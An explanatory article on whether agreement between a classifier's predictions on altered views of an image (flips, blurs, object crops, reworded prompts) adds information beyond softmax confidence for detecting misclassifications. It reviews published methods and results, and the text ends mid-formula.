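# Agreement across alternative views of an image as a confidence signal for deep classifiers

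## The question and how a confidence signal is scored

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "canoe". Even the best classifiers, which are deep neural networks, make mistakes. People who use them to screen tissue samples or inspect machine parts therefore want a sign of whether each label is right, so that a person can check the doubtful cases.

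Such a sign could come from running a classifier again on an altered copy of the image, such as one that has been cropped, shifted, mirrored or blurred. Each altered copy is a *view* of the image. The class the network gives for the unchanged image is the *original prediction*, and the class that the same network, or a different one, gives for a view is a *second prediction*. How much their agreement should increase trust in the original prediction depends on what can already be learned from the network's own output.

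### Logits, softmax and the margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the *logits*. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these numbers is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP; some papers write MSR, for maximal softmax response). It is the usual baseline for confidence because it needs no extra computation. The *margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. For example, logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for fox give softmax probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so the MSP is 0.80 and the margin is 1.5. The two measures are closely related, since the ratio of the top two probabilities equals exp(margin), here about 4.5.

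A high MSP does not guarantee a right answer. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute this partly to the exponential, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. In the cat example above, raising the cat logit from 4.0 to 6.0 increases the MSP from 0.80 to 0.97. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received a probability of 91% on average. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network's wrong answers had a mean MSP of 80%.

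A network is *overconfident* where its confidence exceeds its accuracy and *underconfident* where its accuracy exceeds its confidence. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one model can be both, at different confidence levels. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network that was overconfident on average, with a mean MSP of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4% on 1,000 held-out images. By contrast, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation models tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes.

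Neither fault stops the MSP from ranking predictions well. If a network inflated every probability in the same way, the order of its predictions would stay the same. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites C. K. Chow's 1970 result that, with calibrated probabilities, the largest class probability is the optimal score for deciding which predictions to accept. The full result requires probabilities that are right for each image. Calibration is usually measured over averages, which is a weaker condition. Two images can both have an MSP of 0.8 even though the prediction for one has a 95% chance of being correct and the prediction for the other has a 65% chance. A second view can help only by telling such images apart.

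### Kinds of view

Some views alter the image slightly, in ways that should not change its label. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, used five: a mirror flip, a slight horizontal blur, conversion to grey, stronger contrast and a gamma correction, which changes brightness unevenly. In a later paper, *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020), they treat such copies as substitutes for other photographs of the same scene. A mirrored image imitates a shot from the opposite side, and a zoom imitates a different camera setting. They leave out upside-down images, which few photographers take, and warn against mirroring digits. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used gentler changes, including a two-degree rotation and a 10% rise in brightness.

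Researchers first used multiple crops of an image, each showing only part of it, to raise accuracy rather than to measure confidence. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced the GoogLeNet network, took 144 crops from each test image, using four scales, three squares per scale, six cut-outs per square, and a mirror image of each cut-out. It then averaged the softmax outputs. A single network's top-5 error (how often the true class is missing from the five highest-scoring ones) fell from 10.07% with one crop to 9.15% with ten and 7.89% with 144. This averaging is a form of *test-time augmentation* (TTA), and it discards information about where the views disagreed.

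A crop can also depend on the original prediction. In *Having Second Thoughts?*, Lee and Vijayan (2023) pass the name of the predicted class to a segmentation model, which searches the image for a matching region, and then classify that region. In one version they blank out every pixel outside the object's outline. In another they cut out the box that encloses the object, which includes some background, and enlarge it to the network's input size. They then widen the crop in steps. Its *context width* is the amount of surroundings it keeps around the box.

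### Measuring agreement

Suppose a network assigns an image a probability of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. A brightened copy gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a blurred copy gets 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

The crudest measure of agreement is whether the top class stays the same. *Label stability* is the share of views that keep the original predicted class. Here it is one out of two, because the prediction changes for the blurred copy but not for the brightened one. Work on shifted images often uses the opposite quantity, a flip rate. For example, *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) counted how often two copies a few pixels apart received different top classes.

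A *divergence* compares the whole probability vectors. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original vector p to a view's vector q is Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k). It is zero when the vectors are identical, 0.02 for the brightened copy and 0.09 for the blurred one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a related, symmetric measure. Unlike a count of labels, a divergence reflects changes in the probabilities even when the predicted label stays the same.

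Bahat and Shakhnarovich's 2020 paper uses the *mean probability of the original class* over the views and the unchanged image. For the cat this is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.5. This average includes the original MSP, so a good result for this score alone does not show how much the views contributed.

Kalita and Singh also record *confidence deviation*, the average change in the top probability. They point out that it can miss a label change because it compares the two maxima even when they belong to different classes. Both copies of the cat score 0.1, although the label changed for only one of them.

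### AUROC, coverage and selective risk

Each of these scores is meant for *misclassification detection*, which means ranking predictions so that wrong ones score lower than correct ones. The table below lists ten invented predictions, eight of them correct, in order of MSP. Each row shows the result if a user accepts that prediction and all those above it.

| MSP | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
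|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | correct | 30% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.93 | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 0.90 | correct | 60% | 17% |
| 0.84 | correct | 70% | 14% |
| 0.71 | correct | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.58 | wrong | 90% | 22% |
| 0.52 | correct | 100% | 20% |

*Coverage* is the share of predictions accepted, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. A perfect confidence score would keep the risk at zero up to 80% coverage, but here one confident mistake raises the risk at low coverage.

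The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking as the chance that a random correct prediction scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. Three correct predictions score above the wrong one at 0.95, and seven score above the wrong one at 0.58, so the AUROC is 10/16, or 0.625. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

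Real networks do much better than this toy example. The MSP of Gogulapati's overconfident network reached an AUROC of 0.923. The error rate was 7.08% with every prediction accepted, 3.14% at 90% coverage, 1.23% at 80%, and 0.16% at 50%, or eight errors in 5,000 images. A second view has to improve on results like these to justify the extra computation.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AUROC ignores the classifier's accuracy, so a poor classifier whose errors are easy to spot can score higher than a good one whose few errors are hard to spot. Bahat and Shakhnarovich likewise warn against comparing AUROC values unless they come from exactly the same classifier. A fair test of a second view therefore keeps the original predictions fixed and changes only the confidence score.

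Many papers report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead, where lower is better. Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. In the table, the mistake at 0.95 adds about five times as much to the AURC as the mistake at 0.58. Their alternative divides the accepted errors by all predictions, including the rejected ones, which lowers the ratio to 3.5. So a stability score that catches a few very confident mistakes may look better on AURC than on other measures.

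### What one agreement is worth

*Two out of Three (ToT)* (2025), which builds on Lee and Vijayan's crops, describes original predictions as highly accurate when the second prediction matches. To judge a claim like this, one needs to know how accurate the original predictions are overall and how often the second prediction matches a wrong one.

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images, and its prediction on a second view matches the first for 90% of its correct predictions and 45% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 images, 720 correct predictions and 90 wrong ones have a match, so 89% of the 810 matched predictions are correct. Of the 190 without a match, 80 are correct, or 42%. A user who accepts only matched predictions gets 81% coverage and cuts the error rate from 20% to 11%, but rejects 80 correct predictions. As a yes-or-no score, agreement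 has an AUROC of 0.725 in this example.

The result depends on the ratio of the two survival rates. In this example a correct prediction is twice as likely to survive as a wrong one, so agreement doubles the odds of being correct from 4:1 to 8:1. A high rate of agreement does not show that agreement is informative. If 99% of correct and 90% of wrong predictions survived, the two answers would agree on 97% of images, but agreement would raise the chance of being correct only from 80% to 81%. Disagreement would still be a useful warning, since only 29% of the predictions that changed would be correct.

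### The same question at equal confidence

The harder question is whether agreement still distinguishes correct from incorrect predictions among images with the same MSP. A small extension of the Bayes calculation shows why it cannot answer this.

The same 1,000 images could be split by MSP into a high group of 825, with 750 predictions correct and 75 wrong, and a low group of 175, with 50 correct and 125 wrong. If the second view agrees with 95% of predictions in the high group and 15% in the low group, regardless of whether they are correct, it still agrees with 90% of all correct predictions and 45% of all wrong ones. Predictions are also still correct 89% of the time when the second view agrees and 42% when it disagrees. But within the high group, a prediction has a 91% chance of being correct whether or not the second view agrees, and within the low group the chance is 29% either way.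 The second view therefore adds nothing for a user who already has the MSP. Accepting all high-MSP predictions even gives slightly more coverage (82.5%) and a lower error rate (9%) than accepting all predictions on which the views agree.

Stable and unstable predictions can therefore differ in overall accuracy even when the second view adds no information beyond the softmax output. To test whether it adds any, researchers can compare P(correct | MSP = m, agreement) with P(correct | MSP = m, disagreement). In practice, they can group images into narrow bands of MSP or margin and compute the AUROC of the agreement score within each band. A value near 0.5 means that agreement is redundant in that band.

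Published papers differ on what such a comparison should find. Bahat and Shakhnarovich hold that predictions that stay the same under ordinary image changes are more often correct. They illustrate this with two images that have equal MSP, where the correct prediction is steady across views and the wrong one fluctuates. Lee and Vijayan use a crop of the predicted object to confirm or reject the original prediction, and they compare the crop to selective attention in the brain. Kalita and Singh conclude that on clean images, agreement is mostly another form of the model's own confidence.

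## The case that a stable prediction is more likely to be correct

A network that labels 90% of a test set correctly may still mislabel most photographs of one particular dog, while labelling almost every photograph of another correctly. Bahat and Shakhnarovich argue that the relevant measure for a single prediction is *scene-specific accuracy*, the share of correct answers across photographs of the same object or scene. If a network correctly labelled 95 of a hundred photographs of one dog, taken from different angles and in different light, its prediction for one of those photographs, picked at random, would have a 95% chance of being right.

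In practice there is only one photograph, and its true label is unknown. Bahat and Shakhnarovich therefore use altered copies of it in place of additional photographs, and the network's original prediction in place of the true label. They then measure how strongly the network's outputs for the copies support the predicted class.

Replacing the label is the riskier step. A network that calls the dog a wolf in every copy gets a high estimate, although its scene-specific accuracy is zero. The argument therefore also assumes that wrong answers tend to change more than right ones when the picture changes. There is some reason to expect this, because the shape of a dog's head survives a mirror flip or a slight blur, while a mistake may depend on a shadow or a chance alignment with the background that a small change removes. How often errors behave this way has to be measured.

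### A trained error detector

In their 2018 paper, Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested the premise with a *detector*, a small second network that estimates the probability that the classifier has made a mistake. It uses only the classifier's output scores, so it works with any existing classifier. It handles an image in four steps:

1. The classifier processes the original image and the five altered copies described earlier, which gives six lists of logits.
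2. The method sorts the original image's logits from highest to lowest and puts the other five lists in the same class order. If the original ranks cat, dog, fox, then the first column holds all six cat logits and the second holds all six dog logits.
3. It keeps only the first few columns: five for STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), ten for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 20 for ImageNet.
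4. The detector, which has two hidden layers of 70 units each, turns these numbers into a probability of error.

Sorting removes the class identities, so the detector can apply what it learns from mistakes on one class to mistakes on another. When the prediction changes, some later number in the row exceeds the first. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained the detector on images that the classifier had not been trained on, because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on its own training images. Unlike the MSP, the method therefore needs extra labelled images.

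On STL-10, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.807 for a classifier with about 72% accuracy. The table shows two ways of using the views. The middle column gives the result of ranking predictions only by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs for the original and for one copy, and the last column gives the result for the trained detector.

| View | Divergence alone | Detector with original and view |
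|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.813 |
| Mirror flip | 0.809 | 0.834 |
| Higher contrast | 0.798 | 0.824 |
| Blur | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Gamma correction | 0.787 | 0.821 |
| Grey | 0.708 | 0.822 |
| All five | – | 0.846 |

The divergence from a mirrored copy ranked predictions about as well as the MSP. Stability is therefore related to correctness, but this result alone could mean that it measures the same thing as confidence. The last column is more informative, because every detector in it also receives the original logits. Without views, the detector barely improved on the MSP, but adding all five views raised its AUROC by another 0.033. The grey copy was a poor signal by itself but helped the detector about as much as the others. Many of the divergences were only weakly correlated with one another, which fits with five views working better than any single one.

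This is close to a comparison at equal confidence, but it doesn't show why the views helped. Disagreement among them may have revealed errors, or averaging six noisy sets of scores may have given a better estimate than using one.

Views helped less on larger datasets. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was 59% accurate, the AUROC was 0.834 for the MSP, 0.848 for the detector without views and 0.864 for the full detector. On ImageNet, where the classifier was 81% accurate, views raised the detector's AUROC from 0.866 to 0.875. The gains from views on the three datasets were 0.033, 0.016 and 0.009, though the classifiers also differed.

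Bahat and Shakhnarovich also report a much larger ImageNet gain, from 0.806 for the MSP to 0.884 for the full detector, when a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the top five. The MSP is a weak baseline here because it measures confidence only in the top class. They tried summing the five highest probabilities instead, but this gave worse results.

Views helped more with objects from classes the classifier had not been trained on. Bahat and Shakhnarovich removed two of the ten STL-10 classes, trained a classifier on the other eight, and then showed it images from all ten. The detector had to flag both the unfamiliar objects and ordinary mistakes. They trained it on the outputs of additional classifiers, each trained without two of the eight remaining classes. Across ten choices of the removed pair, the detector without views had an average AUROC of 0.716, almost the same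 as the MSP's 0.715. With views, the detector averaged 0.762 and beat the MSP for every pair.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested unfamiliar images from a different dataset by mixing photographs of house numbers into the STL-10 images. A detector trained only on STL-10 scored 0.825, against 0.818 for the MSP. Adding CIFAR-100 images to its training as examples of unfamiliar input raised its score to 0.898. In 2019, Bahat and Shakhnarovich worked with Irani to apply the idea to images altered by an attacker.

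### Averaging without a detector

The 2020 method of Bahat and Shakhnarovich has no detector to train. It uses the mean probability of the original class as the confidence score. They still needed some labelled images to choose views that worked well, so they set aside 2% to 10% of each dataset and selected sets of 13 to 40 views.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tried a variant based on *bootstrapping*, or repeated random sampling from the data at hand. From the copies of one image, they draw a new collection of the same size, in which some copies appear more than once and others not at all, and average its scores. They repeat this at least 100 times, so each image gets many scores instead of one. To rank the images, they sort the scores for all images into one descending list and look at a window at the top. The image that appears most often in the window ranks first. They then delete its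 entries and repeat the procedure for second place, and so on. Bootstrapping assumes independent samples, and they acknowledge that copies of one photograph are not independent.

They report results as *AORC*, the area over the risk-coverage curve, scaled so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Their appendix lists the same values for AORC and AUROC, so the figures below can be read as AUROC multiplied by 100. The two measures are equal under Traub and colleagues' definition of risk, because each pair in which a wrong prediction ranks above a correct one then reduces the area by the same amount.

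| Dataset and network | Accuracy | MSP | Average over views | With bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 93.8% | 93.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-8 | 74.4% | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| STL-10, Wide ResNet | 89.1% | 91.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 84.89 | 86.27 | 86.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt | 79.3% | 86.23 | 87.31 | 87.35 |
| SVHN, VGG-8 | 89.6% | 69.0 | 83.9 | 81.2 |

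Most of the gains are between one and two points, and bootstrapping adds little. With the ResNeXt gain, a user who can tolerate a 1% error rate can accept another 1.7% of images, or 818 out of 49,000. The views also raised the score of an ensemble of five STL-10 networks from 92.2 to 93.2.

SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, is the exception. At a 1% error rate, coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.56, or 9,013 more images out of 22,778. Coverage had unusually large room to improve because the MSP ranked this network's predictions so badly. The same type of network scored 93.0 on CIFAR-10.

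The SVHN result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that views act like further photographs of the scene. The chosen views included shifts of up to 14 pixels in images only 32 pixels wide. When Bahat and Shakhnarovich also used the average over these views to choose the class, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 76.6%, but averaging over views on ImageNet raised ResNeXt's accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 79.8%. The SVHN views were good at separating right answers from wrong ones even though the network often misclassified the shifted digits.

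Newer experiments support the averaging result more than the use of divergence alone. Kalita and Singh averaged confidence over mirror flips and two-pixel shifts for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which raised the AUROC from 0.920 for the MSP to 0.939. For another 13 networks, in which only the final layer was trained on CIFAR-10, both scores had an AUROC of 0.865.

No score that measured change between views, including one based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, beat the MSP on the first group. On STL-10, where Bahat and Shakhnarovich had found that divergence and the MSP performed equally well, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.950 on Kalita and Singh's convolutional networks, and label stability had 0.766. This shows that stability can be a much weaker signal than confidence on the same dataset, but it does not directly repeat the 2018 test, because these networks were about 95% accurate and label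 stability is a cruder measure than divergence.

### How the useful views depend on the data and the training

To compare views, Bahat and Shakhnarovich scored each prediction by the network's confidence on one altered copy, without the original image. The table shows some of the results, again multiplied by 100. The last two columns are for two STL-10 networks, one trained with mirrored copies of its training images and one without.

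| View | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | STL-10, mirrored training | STL-10, no mirrored training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 68.1 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Mirror flip | 38.6 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
| Five pixels down | 68.0 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| Three-degree rotation | 66.6 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| Upside down | 39.4 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| Colour channels swapped | 67.3 | 63.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

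The results support the warning against mirroring digits. A mirror flip did little harm on photographs, but on the house numbers in SVHN its score was below 50, which means the network tended to be more confident about the mirrored copy when its original prediction was wrong than when it was right. Swapping the colour channels hardly mattered for house numbers, whose colour doesn't indicate which digit they show, but it did considerable harm on photographs.

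No single SVHN view in the table beat the unchanged image, but averaging over the full set of views raised the score by almost 15 points. Choosing views by their individual scores could therefore miss good combinations.

Networks often train on both original and mirrored images, which encourages them to give an image and its mirror image the same answer. A mirrored view may therefore be less useful for judging whether the answer is right. Averaging the original with its mirror image raised the score by only 0.25 points for the STL-10 network trained this way, compared with 1.39 for the one trained without mirrored copies. With the full set of views, the gains were closer, at 1.28 and 1.84 points respectively.

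A set of views that works well for one classifier may work poorly for another, even on the same images. Someone using the method on new data would need labelled examples to check their choice of views. Bahat and Shakhnarovich leave automating that choice to future work.

### Agreement checks for CLIP-type classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far learned a fixed list of classes from labelled images. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, instead learned from pairs of images and captions. It converts an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into two vectors and measures their similarity. To classify an image, it compares the image with one phrase, or *prompt*, for each class and picks the closest. This allows a second kind of check, which keeps the image the same and changes the wording of the prompts.

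In *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022) varied both the prompt and the image. They compared CLIP's prediction from the bare class names with its predictions from 40 standard prompts, another 40, and all 80 together. They also compared its predictions for the original image and its mirror image, which worked better than using rotations or crops. If any of these comparisons produced a different class, they marked the prediction as low-confidence.

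On ImageNet, CLIP was right about 64.18% of all images but only 21.58% of those in the low-confidence group. The published figures imply that this group held about a fifth of the images and that CLIP was right about roughly 75% of the rest. Disagreement was therefore a strong sign of error, though about a quarter of the predictions without it were also wrong. The check also worked for LiT, a similar model, whose accuracy was 31.18% in the low-confidence group and 68.26% overall.

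As a ranking score, agreement reached an AUROC above 0.8, compared with about 0.7 for the highest logit. The comparison favors agreement because the highest logit is a poor confidence score for CLIP. It measures how well the winning class matches the image but, unlike the MSP, ignores how close the other classes come. An elephant photograph can match both "tusker" and "Asian elephant" very well, and CLIP misclassified 96% of ImageNet's tuskers as other elephants.

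In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both scores for the same version of CLIP on ImageNet and measured an AUROC of 0.660 for the highest logit and 0.810 for the MSP. Their prompts differed from those of Ge and colleagues, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the MSP appears to do about as well as the agreement score. *ViLU* (2025) also describes a softmax-based score as a strong baseline when the model is accurate enough. Ge and colleagues had called the MSP unreliable for CLIP because its scores are poorly calibrated, but they plotted only the highest logit for comparison. Their results therefore do not show that agreement adds anything to the MSP.

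Similarity between views also helps predict whether adapting a model to an image will correct a wrong answer. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that adjust CLIP to each test image, for example by tuning the prompt to make the average prediction over several views more decisive. More than 90% of these adjustments either left the correctness of the answer unchanged or made a correct answer wrong. With an AUROC of about 0.9, similarity between the predictions for different views identified the adjustments that would correct a wrong answer. On ImageNet, a softmax-based score reached an AUROC of only 0.64 for one of these methods.

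These figures do not measure how well agreement detects errors. The adjustment works by making the views agree, so it changes little when they already agree. If CLIP gives the same wrong answer for every view, the adjustment will probably not help, and skipping it because of the high similarity score is the right choice, even though the answer is wrong.

*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that altering images makes CLIP overconfident. CLIP can make a confident prediction from a crop that covers 8% of the picture and shows only background. Methods that keep the most confident views may then select that crop over one that contains the object.

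### Models that answer in words

Some newer models take an image and a question and write an answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested such models by changing the images slightly, for example by shifting them a few pixels, and by rewording the questions. Many answers changed, even from leading models of the time such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stable answers were far more likely to be correct. The stability of small open models' answers also helped predict whether much larger closed models were right, which suggests that stability partly reflects how hard a question is.

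Charts allow a cleaner test, because a program can redraw the same data in a different style without changing the correct answer. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew each chart in eight styles and asked three models the same question about every version. Their confidence score was the share of versions on which a model gave its most common answer. This score predicted correctness better than the model's average log-probability for the words of its answer on two of the three models, and tied with it on the third. It also predicted correctness better than agreement among eight answers to a single drawing, so redrawing the chart gave information about correctness that repeated sampling did not.

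Khanbayov and Kurban also work out when high agreement guarantees a correct answer. If a model's errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, neither can get more than half of the responses, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, no level of agreement is enough. Among the charts where the most common answer was wrong, errors were usually closer to the second case. At the median concentration of errors, agreement would have to exceed roughly 67% to 75%, depending on the model, to rule out a wrong answer.

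## The case for checking a crop of the predicted object

Lee and Vijayan's *second-thought certification* (STCert) uses the network's original prediction to choose the second view. If a network labels a picture "canoe", STCert looks for a canoe in it and checks whether the network gives that part the same label. A mirror flip or a blur, by contrast, does not depend on the predicted class.

The idea comes from research on selective attention. Under the *searchlight hypothesis*, the brain filters sensory input and keeps what is relevant to the current task. Lee and Vijayan give the example of a siren in the street. People who hear it look for a police car or an ambulance, and because they know what those look like, they can ignore everything else and find the source quickly. An ordinary classifier has only the first stage of this process, which goes from the image to an answer. STCert adds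 a second stage, which uses that answer to search the image again.

The analogy explains the design but is not evidence that it works. Someone who expects to see a police car may also mistake a white van for one.

### From a label to a second look

An ImageNet classifier cannot search for an object by name, so STCert borrows two large pretrained models. Grounding DINO takes a phrase and draws boxes around the parts of an image that match it. SAM (the Segment Anything Model) then traces the outline of the object in each box. The method has four steps:

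1. The classifier labels the whole image.
2. The name of the predicted class becomes the prompt for Grounding DINO and SAM, which return the matching regions. If they find none, STCert tries the name of a broader category, such as "dog" for a breed of dog.
3. The same classifier labels each region separately.
4. If at least one region gets the original class, STCert certifies the prediction. Otherwise it rejects it.

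Sometimes neither prompt finds a region, so there is nothing to classify and the prediction remains uncertified. On ordinary images, Lee and Vijayan count these "no box" cases separately from rejections.

STCert can only accept or reject an answer, not correct it. It also needs far more computation than the MSP, because the two added models use more than the classifier itself.

### Results with a blank background

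Lee and Vijayan tested six ImageNet networks without retraining them: ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG19, DenseNet121, ResNeXt101 and a vision transformer (ViT). The images came from five subsets of ImageNet's validation set, called Mixed_10, Mixed_13, Living_9, Big_12 and Geirhos_16. The number in each name is the number of broad categories, each of which contains several of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The networks could still predict any of the 1,000 classes.

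Lee and Vijayan used the categories to separate two kinds of error. Mistaking one breed of dog for another is an error *within* a category, and mistaking a dog for a lion is an error *across* categories. They consider errors across categories more dangerous.

In the first version of STCert, the classifier makes its second prediction from the object's pixels on a blank background. This prediction agreed with the original on 64% to 80% of images, depending on the network and subset. ResNet50 had the highest agreement on every subset and VGG19 the lowest.

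On Mixed_10, agreement ranged from 71% to 80%, and 65% to 74% of all images had predictions that were both certified and correct. If the ends of these ranges belong to the same networks, about 92% of certified predictions were correct. Both kinds of error became rarer, and errors across categories fell more. The other four subsets showed the same pattern.

A filter that rejected a quarter of all predictions at random would also remove about a quarter of the mistakes, so the fall in errors should be compared with the loss of correct answers. STCert rejected many correct answers, lowering the share of images with a correct, accepted answer by roughly ten points or more. This implies that the networks were originally right on about 75% to 84% of the images, or somewhat more, so certification did raise accuracy among the accepted predictions.

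The larger fall in errors across categories fits how the method works. If a network labels a terrier a spaniel, the prompt "spaniel" will probably still find the dog, and the classifier will receive the same misleading fur and ears again. If it labels the terrier a lion, the detector may find no lion. Even if the detector draws a box around the dog, the two predictions will agree only if the classifier repeats a much stranger mistake.

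### Why blanking harms the classifier

Lee and Vijayan suspected that many rejections of correct answers came from the blank pixels themselves. Training photographs do not have large uniform areas around a cut-out object, and a network can learn to rely on simple statistics such as average brightness. Blanking the background also changes those statistics.

Experiments on *missingness bias*, the distortion caused by how researchers remove part of an image, support this explanation. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out small square patches of ImageNet photographs shifts a ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image black, the predictions have little to do with its content. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which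 a ResNet-50 instead gives plausible but wrong classes for partly masked images.

Vision transformers can avoid the problem. They divide an image into patches, called tokens, and can process only the visible ones. STCert's ViT instead processed the blank pixels as part of the image. Its predictions agreed across views on 73% of Mixed_10 images, compared with 80% for ResNet50.

A classifier is much more accurate on images with the background blanked out if it has trained on such images. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, trained separate networks on full images, on crops that kept some background, and on crops with the background blanked out. The table gives each network's accuracy on test images of the same kind as its training images.

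| Dataset | Full image | Crop | Blanked crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FungiTastic (mushroom species) | 66.8% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 90.3% | 91.3% | 89.2% |
| Hard ImageNet (15 classes with typical backgrounds) | 97.3% | 97.6% | 95.4% |
| Spawrious (dog breeds with swapped backgrounds) | 43.2% | 91.3% | 95.3% |

On the first three datasets, blanking scores two or three points lower than an ordinary crop. Some of that loss may come from missing context or inaccurate outlines. Blanking helps only on Spawrious, an artificial dataset in which each breed appears with one kind of background in training and a different one in the test. Much of the harm may therefore arise because STCert's classifiers weren't trained on blanked images. Lee and Vijayan suggest training the second classifier on the extracted regions but leave this for future work.

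### The box and its surroundings

The second version of STCert avoids blank pixels by using the whole box around the object. On Mixed_10, it certified more correct predictions than the blanking version did for all six networks. Errors still fell compared with the original predictions, and errors across categories again fell more than errors within them.

A network seems able to classify ordinary crops well without having trained on them. In a later paper, *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) ran an unmodified ConvNeXt network on ImageNet and measured 82.35% accuracy on full images and 82.23% on object crops. SigLIP2, a model of the same type as CLIP, lost more accuracy, falling from 82.12% to 77.15%.

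Lee and Vijayan then tested five context widths. As the width grew, STCert certified more correct predictions on all five subsets. It also certified more wrong ones, but their number grew more slowly.

Widening the box raises coverage, much as lowering an MSP threshold does, which makes this result less impressive. If the box grew to cover the whole image, the two views would be identical and STCert would certify every prediction, including the mistakes. For a network that is right on 80% of images, certifying extra predictions at random would add about four correct ones for each wrong one. A wider box improves the check only if it does better than a simpler rule for accepting extra predictions.

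The ViT gained the most from context and ResNet50 the least. ResNet18 needed more context than ResNet50, although the two share a basic design. Lee and Vijayan suggest that deeper networks may learn an object's own features better. They also propose using the method to measure how much a network relies on context, since a network that gives the same answer without the surroundings probably did not need them. But widening the box to add context also shows the object at a smaller scale, closer to its size in the original picture, so context may not explain the whole gain.

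A tight crop can lead to the rejection of a correct prediction because it leaves out necessary information. For some classes, context raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Canoe was among the ten classes that gained most from context on all six networks. A canoe has a simple shape with few distinctive details, so on a blank background it is hard to tell from other long, narrow objects. Butcher shops and confectionery stores also gained strongly on all six. These are places rather than objects, so a tight outline may remove much of what identifies them.

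### When a wrong label finds a matching region

STCert can also fail in the opposite way, by certifying a wrong answer. Lee and Vijayan examined ResNet18's cross-category errors on Mixed_10 that passed the check. Of the eight examples they show, six contain both the labelled object and the predicted one, and another is mislabelled in ImageNet.

In one case the label was "canoe" and the certified prediction was "paddle". A photograph of someone in a canoe usually includes a paddle. Given the prompt "paddle", the detector finds the paddle, and the classifier correctly recognizes it in the crop. STCert has confirmed that the picture contains a paddle, but the benchmark counts the prediction as wrong because the label names the canoe. Other closely related pairs of labels and certified predictions included a pickup truck and a car wheel, a notebook computer and a computer keyboard, and a drum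 and a drumstick.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the use. Either label might be acceptable for an image search engine, but a system that must report the main object would give a wrong answer marked as reliable.

Results from Janouskova and colleagues also suggest that the prompt can determine which object the classifier labels. In their 2024 experiments on ImageNet, they used the true label to find the object, which is possible only in a test. A network trained on these crops was right on 85.56% of images, compared with 82.35% for one that used full images. On the images where earlier corrections of ImageNet agree about the label, the two were almost equal, at 91.99% with crops and 92.01% with full images. The gain therefore probably came mostly from images with several objects or doubtful labels, where the prompt picked out the intended object. A wrong prompt can also direct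 the classifier to the wrong object.

The predicted object may also be missing from the picture altogether. For STCert to certify such a mistake, two things must happen:

P(certified | wrong) = P(region found | wrong) × P(a region gets the same wrong class | region found, wrong)

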